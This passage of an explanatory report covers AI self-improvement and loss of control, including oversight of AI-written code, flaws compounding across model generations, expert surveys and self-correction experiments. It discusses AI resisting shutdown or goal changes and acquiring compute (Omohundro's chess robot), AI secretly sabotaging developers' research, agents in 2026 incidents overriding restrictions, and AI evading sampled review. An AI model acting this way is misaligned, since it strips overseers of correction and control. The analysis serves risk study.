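People influence what a new model becomes by checking the code, data and experiments that go into it. If AI systems produce more of this material and the number of human reviewers doesn't keep up, people will check a smaller share of it and may miss a mistake, or a deliberate change, that affects the next model.

Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. If its engineers now produce eight times as much code but reviewers can read no more than before, the reviewers will see one line in eight. The company has therefore added an automated reviewer, which is also Claude. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Another Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. One employee wrote that on days when everything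 breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

People could supervise AI research by checking a random sample of changes, just as a tax office controls fraud without auditing every return. If they inspect 50 changes out of 1,000, and one change in ten contains a certain kind of fault, they have a better than 99% chance of finding an example. If only one of the 1,000 changes contains it, they have a 95% chance of missing it. Sampling is therefore good for finding common mistakes but would probably miss a single change that matters a great deal. It would be even less reliable if an AI system could predict which changes people would inspect.

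An automated reviewer can read all thousand changes, so there is no need to rely on a sample. However, a reviewer trained in much the same way as the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots. If the two models also share unwanted aims, the reviewer may let through the changes that people would most want to check.

### Flaws pass to successors

A model that writes training examples or grades answers for its successor influences the successor's aims as well as its abilities. If the successor inherits flaws that nobody removes, it may pass them on to the next model. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in its current models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

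If each generation preserves 99% of the relevant behaviour of the one before, the share that remains after *n* generations is 0.99^*n*, or about 82% after 20 generations. This assumes that every generation loses the same proportion, that lost behaviour never comes back and that nobody repairs anything. It also treats all behaviour as equally important, although the missing 18% could be just a polite tone and a preference for short answers, or could include letting people switch the system off.

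Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. If each generation preserves 99.9%, 98% remains after 20 generations, but if each preserves 95%, only 36% does. If each generation lost 1% and people repaired half of that loss, about 90% would remain. But if flawed systems were also worse at passing behaviour on, and the loss started at 1% and doubled each generation, just 18% would be left after seven generations. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Speed matters because 20 generations take two decades at one a year, but less than two years at one a month.

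The best objection is that developers can train every new model towards the same written principles and human judgements instead of copying its predecessor, so errors don't accumulate from one generation to the next. This works as long as people supply the standard and check the result. If AI systems write the training examples and do the grading, each new model learns the original principles only through its predecessor's interpretation of them.

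Another hope is that smarter systems will notice and correct their own flaws. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that a system able to change itself would do so according to its own preferences. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder. Anthropic leaves both possibilities open. Well-aligned models might discover better alignment methods than people have, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't.

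### Almost any goal gives a reason to resist correction

The first three arguments apply even if AI systems have no wish to escape anyone's control. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives a reason to expect something like such a wish. He argues that even a system with a harmless goal may behave harmfully unless its designers are careful.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Suppose the robot will run for a year and wins 100 games a month, or 1,200 in total. If it spends the first month rewriting its software and doubles its rate as a result, it wins 200 games in each of the other eleven months, or 2,200 in total. If someone switches it off after six months, it wins far fewer, and if someone changes its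 goal to playing checkers, it stops trying to win at chess. A robot that ranks its options by the number of chess games won will therefore try to improve itself and to prevent both the shutdown and the change of goal. More computers would also help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them.

This reason to self-improve applies only to goals that extend far enough into the future for the improvement to make up for the time spent on it. By the same calculation, if the robot had only a month left to run, it would lose 100 games by stopping to improve itself.

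Omohundro also allowed exceptions to the rule that a system will protect its goals. A system might have a goal that refers to the goal itself, or might save space by deleting parts of its goal that it never expects to use. It might also visibly adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. He considered it hopeless to forbid self-improvement with software barriers, because a capable system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. For instance, it could build a second system to make the changes it could not make to itself.

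*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an article on the website of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves that the program searches. Unplugging the computer is not a move in chess, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to prevent it. This is true of chess programs, but a language model that runs commands on a computer can take a much wider range of actions, some of which could interfere with the people supervising it.

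It is uncertain how strongly such a model pursues any one goal. Omohundro claimed only that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers train their models to follow instructions and accept correction. This training was not reliable, since in 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents had gone far beyond what anyone asked them to do. The incidents are stronger evidence that agents will override restrictions to finish a task than that they care about their own survival.

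### One developer pulls far ahead

A small lead can become a large one if the leader's research accelerates first. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes the company's research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. The Institute for Progress warns that the models a company uses internally could then be far stronger than anything the public can use, which might give the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking or persuasion.

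Competition makes a company less likely to keep its best model to itself, because it would lose customers and investors to one that does not. Ege Erdil told Transformer that when companies don't release a better model, "the reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Davidson thought this might change once AI systems did most of the research, because a company could then gain more by using its best model than by selling it. A company can evidently have a model that outsiders can't use, whatever its reasons for holding it back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, as Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

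This is a different kind of loss of control, since the people who run the leading company might still control its AI while everyone else would have lost their say. But a large lead could also make an AI system that escaped control harder to stop. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected to Bengio's argument in 2023, saying that a rogue AI would have to defeat people who by then had powerful AI of their own. Another reader replied that rapid improvement might produce the rogue system before those defences existed. Several developers at about the same level could keep one another's systems in check, provided that the defending systems were aligned. If one system were years ahead, the others might be of little use against it.

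### Whether people could switch the system off

Hinton said in 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent system would talk people out of using the off switch. Even without such persuasion, someone has to notice the problem in time, reach every copy of the system and accept the disruption of stopping it. That disruption grows as a company or government comes to rely on the system, and finding every copy is hard if some run on other people's computers.

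So far, people have been able to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that one of the incidents of 2026 had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The objection is a good one for today's systems, but it is less reassuring if the off switch works mainly because they aren't capable enough to get around it.

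Self-improvement could remove that limit. The Institute for Progress warns that serious harm becomes more likely if models improve much faster than companies' methods for monitoring and controlling them, and that more capable models could do more damage once they escaped oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a more capable group of agents than those in the summer 2026 incidents, with about the same degree of misalignment, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

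### Whether safety research would keep up

If AI speeds up research, it should speed up safety research too. Anthropic tested this in early 2026 by giving Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

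The agents proposed and ran all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when there is a score to improve. It is much weaker evidence about problems with no obvious score, such as whether a model that behaves well in a test would behave well if it had real power.

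If safety research and the rest of AI research both became ten times as fast, researchers would solve as many safety problems per generation of models as before, and the objection would hold for those problems. It would fail for anything that doesn't speed up, such as legislation. It would also fail if safety research came to depend on the models whose alignment was in doubt, unless people could check the work independently.

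### Whether an AI would want to build a successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts most of the case for worrying about advanced AI. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the system that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. He concludes that a system that understood this would decline to build a successor until it knew how to align one with its own goals. Salib first posted the argument in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement.

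Salib argues that the first AI might fail to give its successor the same goal, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer specifies. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, as though keys were valuable in themselves.

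An AI trained to make paper clips might similarly come to value bending metal. If it used the original reward to train a successor, the successor might find that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting instead. The people who wanted paper clips would be pleased, but the successor would no longer pursue what the first AI values. The first AI couldn't easily copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal would be spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

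According to Salib, whether AI systems would hold back from improving themselves depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning the successor. He thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest and aligning a successor the hardest. If the AI systems had any influence over it, AI progress would then pause at roughly human level, and people would have a chance to solve alignment before it continued. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, nothing would stop the systems from improving themselves. But people can already improve AI, so they would presumably solve alignment soon too.

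Salib and Omohundro both assume that a system will try to preserve its goals, and the chess robot shows why they reach different conclusions. Suppose an upgrade would double the robot's rate of winning but has a probability *p* of replacing its goal of winning at chess with another goal. The robot would win an average of 2,200 × (1 − *p*) games with the upgrade and 1,200 without it, so it should upgrade if *p* is below about 45%. Omohundro is therefore right when the risk to the goal is small compared with the benefit, and Salib is right when it is large.

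Some kinds of self-improvement also carry little of this danger. A system that got faster processors or wrote itself a better scaffold would keep the same weights, and so would probably keep much the same goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk for an AI, though he thinks that much greater speed alone might change its priorities.

The largest gap in the argument is that the AI may not get to decide whether AI improves. Salib concedes that people might push AI beyond human level. In 2026, models were already helping companies build their successors because people instructed them to. A system that expected its developers to replace it anyway would gain little by refusing, and might do better to help and try to pass on its own goals.

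Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop people from building more advanced ones, for example by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. This might prevent an intelligence explosion, but AI systems that secretly sabotaged their developers' research would already be out of control.

### Whether people can choose to slow down

No one paused in response to the pause letter of 2023, and Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares using them to study alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, because models had become very informative about what can go wrong. That July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the United States government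 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

The signatories thought no company or country could easily slow down alone. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does best by going ahead whatever the others do. Salib suggests it may instead be a "stag hunt", in which each would prefer to slow down if sure the others would too. Reliable inspections could be enough to solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which would put it in a stag hunt.

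Sceptics see such warnings as a possible business strategy, according to Scientific American. It reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". If a company accepted a delay that hurt its business, that would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

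The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the group's median estimate of how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic had put off one training run but had not stopped its research. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company used the six weeks to fix real weaknesses, a benefit that an estimate of lost time doesn't measure.

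Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. The group estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit, and suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays all come from a model with wide uncertainty.

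A waiting period gives people time to test a model before it influences its successor, and it reduces the number of generations in a year. But 14 days is very little time for testing. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judges that the new offer amounts to slowing down to 85. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

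OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's announcement. It wants AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. The company's reason is that even with perfect alignment "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This concern goes further than most of the arguments above, since it would apply even to an AI with no flaws to pass on. But the plan needs an agreed way to measure how much smarter than people a system is, and rivals would have to accept the result.

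The Institute for Progress would set thresholds for particular research activities instead. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to new uses of existing models. The institute considers the risks hard to evaluate on present evidence. Its plan has the advantage of letting people who disagree about the risks agree in advance on what would count as a warning sign.

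Any agreement also needs a way to check compliance. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The inspection systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Goldstein adds that a global pause isn't achievable without China.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because they think making superhuman AI safe will take many years. In September, Amodei hoped that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. But he said in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even one extra year would use up the whole lead.

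## How many experts shared the worry

Researchers have often polled their colleagues about whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and sometimes about an intelligence explosion, but hardly ever about whether an explosion would lead to a catastrophe. Someone can fear a catastrophe without sharing the worry that Hinton expressed on television, that people would lose control of AI through its self-improvement. They might fear, for example, that terrorists will use a model to design a virus. Some researchers who expect an explosion may not share Hinton's worry either, because they look forward to it.

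### Where the 36% came from

In a 2023 Scientific American article, Hunt supported a warning about self-improvement with a "2023 survey of AI experts", 36% of whom feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure had made the news that April, when Stanford University included it in its annual AI Index report. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, attributed the view to "a third of researchers".

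Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran the poll for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They surveyed people in one branch of AI, natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications in the previous three years. The results cover only those 327, who made up about 5% of the researchers who met that condition.

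Respondents read a statement that it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The 36% includes everyone who agreed or weakly agreed. There was no neutral option, and respondents were instructed to choose a weak answer if they leaned slightly to one side. The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from a label that Michael and colleagues used in their paper but did not show to respondents.

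Someone who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2% could reasonably agree with the statement that it was plausible without being especially afraid. But the South African news site IT-Online reported that more than a third of experts believed AI "will cause" one.

The 36% figure may also understate concern, because some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others rejected the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems. But the statement is not about self-improvement. A faulty missile-warning system that started a war would satisfy it, so the figure can't support Hunt's argument.

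### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 their research group, AI Impacts, emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. It paid each participant $50 and, to keep the survey short, gave most questions to only a random subset of participants.

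AI Impacts asked one subset of 299 people how likely a version of the intelligence explosion argument was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. The 2023 column comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the others from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

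| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

Grace and colleagues point out that a majority gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct. In 2023 that majority was 53%, with a margin of error of about six points, but 71% gave it about an even chance or less.

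The question also differs slightly from the one that matters for AI safety. It starts with "if", so a researcher could accept the argument and still doubt that AI would ever do most research. And it is about technology in general, so someone who expected AI software to improve explosively while factories and drug trials kept their usual pace might well have answered "unlikely".

Other participants had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimate the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% and 60%. The typical respondent therefore expected an enormous change eventually but not a sudden one. Several of the arguments about losing control, such as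 the lack of time to prepare, depend on the change being fast.

The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of the six venues, a response rate of 17%. It ended in August, before ChatGPT was released. Over the following year, the date by which respondents collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but opinion on the explosion argument hardly changed. During the year of GPT-4 and the open letters, researchers seem to have come to expect very capable AI sooner, without becoming more convinced that it would accelerate its own development.

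Their answers about extinction were just as stable. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and worded the question differently for different groups.

| Cause named in the question | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
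| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | 5% (14.4%) |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 10% or more.

About 68% of these people thought that good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. When AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress would make them most hopeful about the future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. About 55% thought that other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The same survey can therefore be accurately cited to show that experts take extinction seriously or that they find the public's fears confused.

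None of the three extinction questions mentions self-improvement. The one about control comes closest, but people could also lose control of a system that human engineers had built without AI's help. Multiplying respondents' estimates for an explosion and for extinction wouldn't show how likely they thought extinction through self-improvement was, because that calculation needs their estimate of extinction if an explosion happened.

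### How much the answers are worth

The extinction table shows a higher median for losing control of AI than for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction and so can't be more probable. After the 2022 round, AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions. It might also be a known bias, in which a more specific story seems more likely because it is easier to picture. The same gap appeared in 2023 with at least four times as many people answering each question, so chance is a poor explanation.

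Other changes of wording had larger effects. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116. People who named a year for a given probability put the tasks milestone 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events. A median of 5% is therefore better read as "unlikely, but not negligible" than as a measured chance of one in twenty.

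It is also unclear how well the 15% who answered represent the 85% who did not. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints the invitation to a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran more than a decade earlier, in which they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". AI Impacts looked for differences between the two groups. People who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average recipient, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. But seniority made little difference to the answers. About 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty years in their field.

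The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A survey of people who were already worried would have had quite different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the first extinction question. Even before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. This survey took place more than two years later and gave people ranges to choose from, but much of the difference is probably due to who decided to attend.

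People who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their participants have no unusual skill at prediction. Participants may not have studied the dangers either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the problem may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

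Some of the 2023 forecasts can now be compared with events. Respondents collectively expected AI to need 22 years before it could routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years before it could solve a famous open problem. By July 2026, AI was already "making frontier math breakthroughs", according to a comment by Shantanu Jain of OpenAI on *Pacing the Frontier*. When respondents named jobs that would be among the last for machines to take over fully, they most often chose computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own work. They seem to have badly underestimated how fast AI would advance in the skills that AI research needs. This is reason to discount their doubts about a rapid intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the risk of extinction, which also depends on how well people deal with the danger.

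### What researchers said in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This finding comes closer than any of the survey results to showing that experts believe self-improvement is the route to catastrophe.

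Most of the interviewees thought automating AI research would make other dangers worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 of the interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it, and in six they feared that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. In 16 interviews, people also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, such as that a shortage of compute or data might prevent it. So at least some of these researchers ranked automated AI research among the most serious risks without being convinced that it would cause explosive growth.

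The figure of 20 out of 25 describes the people interviewed, not AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they had found through papers on recursive self-improvement, related workshops, personal contacts and the recommendations of earlier interviewees. They deliberately included critics, but people with no interest in the subject were unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept. Field alone devised the themes for sorting the answers, and Claude did the sorting for the paper's charts, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

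The interviews are more useful for showing why people disagreed. Staff at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated research, and said they regularly discussed it at work with their managers' encouragement. The nine academics were more divided. Several expected major obstacles, and one PhD student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Another said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

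Each group had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers also acknowledged that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so agreement among staff there partly reflects who chose to join. The companies' staff had better information about the newest models but also more to gain from believing in them.

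### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. An early version of the letter's website lists 1,171 signatories employed by frontier AI companies. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324, and it eventually reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

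Unlike the two open letters of 2023, this one connects self-improvement directly with loss of control. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI's abilities then growing too fast for people to understand or control. They requested tools for slowing down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had only a 5% chance could therefore sign as a precaution.

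The signatures show that the worry had reached the top of the companies concerned, but not how common it was among their staff. The 1,386 signatories would be about 14% of those who could have signed if that group numbered 10,000, but less than 5% if it numbered 30,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. Some who did sign may have been influenced by their bosses' names on the list or by the previous week's news.

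The signatories' reasons differed too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish that coordination might be needed. He said companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

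## Whether the models of 2023 could improve their own answers and programs

Experiments are a better guide than surveys to what the models of 2023 could do. Researchers found that a model could often improve its own work, without any change to its weights, if a test showed what was wrong. When the model had only its own judgement to rely on, reviewing its reasoning usually didn't improve its answers and sometimes made them worse.

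### Answer, criticise, revise

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tried the simplest loop. A model answers a request, and the scaffold sends the answer back to the same model with an instruction to criticise it. The scaffold then sends back both the answer and the criticism, and the model writes a new version. This can happen up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. It then criticised the program as slow, suggested the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, and used the formula in the revised program.

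Madaan and colleagues compared the loop with the same model's first answer on seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In conversation, judges, some of them people and some GPT-4, preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the first reply 25.4%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The paper reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but this combines results from tests that have right answers with judges' preferences between two drafts. The 49-point gain in conversation, for example, is the difference between how often judges preferred the revised reply and how often they preferred the first.

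The mathematics result was poor because the models rarely detected their own mistakes. ChatGPT's criticism of its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and programming by hand and attributed 33 to bad criticism. The models often failed to produce good suggestions, though they could usually carry them out.

The gains from repeating the loop also shrank after the first revision instead of compounding. Averaged over three models, the score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision, then to 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three. By the third round, the easy faults have already been fixed, and the critic still has the same weights as in the first.

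*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the scaffold puts the note into the prompt for the next attempt. In a text-only simulation of household chores, one task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp and failed to switch it on. It noted that it should have found the lamp first, and on the second attempt it did. With such notes the agent completed 130 of 134 chores within 12 attempts, while an agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven.

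For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests, which check that code gives the right output for a given input. It ran them and revised the code if any failed. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, this raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with both tests and notes, and 60% with tests but no notes. With notes but no tests it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was already right and went on to break it. Both differences amount to only four problems, so the exact figures mean little, but other experiments found the same pattern.

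Tests that a model writes for itself can also be wrong. On another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, below GPT-4's 80% in one attempt. On these problems, about 16% of the programs that passed all of the model's own tests were still wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

### Revision without outside feedback

That October, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. They had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again. In one version, the models decided for themselves whether to change their answers. In the other, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as a model was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

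| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews, no outside feedback | With correct answers used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because a right answer could never become wrong. The common-sense questions are multiple choice with five options. Someone told which answers were wrong would fix half of them, on average, by trying two of the other four options at random. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion had used correct answers in this way on a set of general-knowledge questions.

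Huang and colleagues had a different objection to *Self-Refine*. One of its tasks was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words, but only the criticism step clearly told the model to use all of them. When they put this requirement in the first instruction, the model's first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

Getting several copies of a model to criticise one another did not solve the problem either. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, got 83.0% of the school mathematics problems right, while the most common of nine independent answers was right for 88.2% of them.

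Telling a model to find problems may lead it to report some that don't exist. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording, and with one version GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% even when it was told that the answer might be correct. The harm depended a good deal on the model and the wording, but none of the wordings they tried improved accuracy.

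The "yet" in the title was justified, because companies have since trained reasoning models to check their work as they go. These figures therefore don't describe the models of 2026.

### Why a test makes the difference

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *a*. When it reviews its work, it spoils a fraction *h* of its right answers and repairs a fraction *f* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

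*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

which is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ah*. At GPT-4's 95.5% in mathematics, the model would have to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Even if it repaired half of its mistakes, a gain of about 2 points, spoiling one right answer in twenty would cost it almost 5.

A reliable test brings *h* close to zero, because the model leaves a program alone once it passes. Revision then can't do much damage, so even a model that revises poorly improves its results overall. This is why the loop worked well for programs and badly for arithmetic word problems. It could also work where a model judges well without help. For example, Huang and colleagues accept that models can tell whether a reply is inappropriate.

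The condition gets harder to meet as a model improves, because the model has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. It therefore needs an increasingly accurate judge to keep improving its own work.

### A program that improves itself

The loops above improve an answer but do not change the method used to improve it. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, which Eric Zelikman and three colleagues published in October 2023, applied such a method to itself.

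The researchers wrote a short "seed improver" in Python. It takes a program to improve, a function that scores programs, and access to a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code. For that it needs a way of scoring improvers, so STOP lets each candidate improver work on some practice tasks and averages the scores of the resulting programs:

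*û*(*I*) = average over the tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)).

Here *I* is the improver, *s* the program it starts from, *u* the scoring function for that task and *L* the language model. The recursion is then

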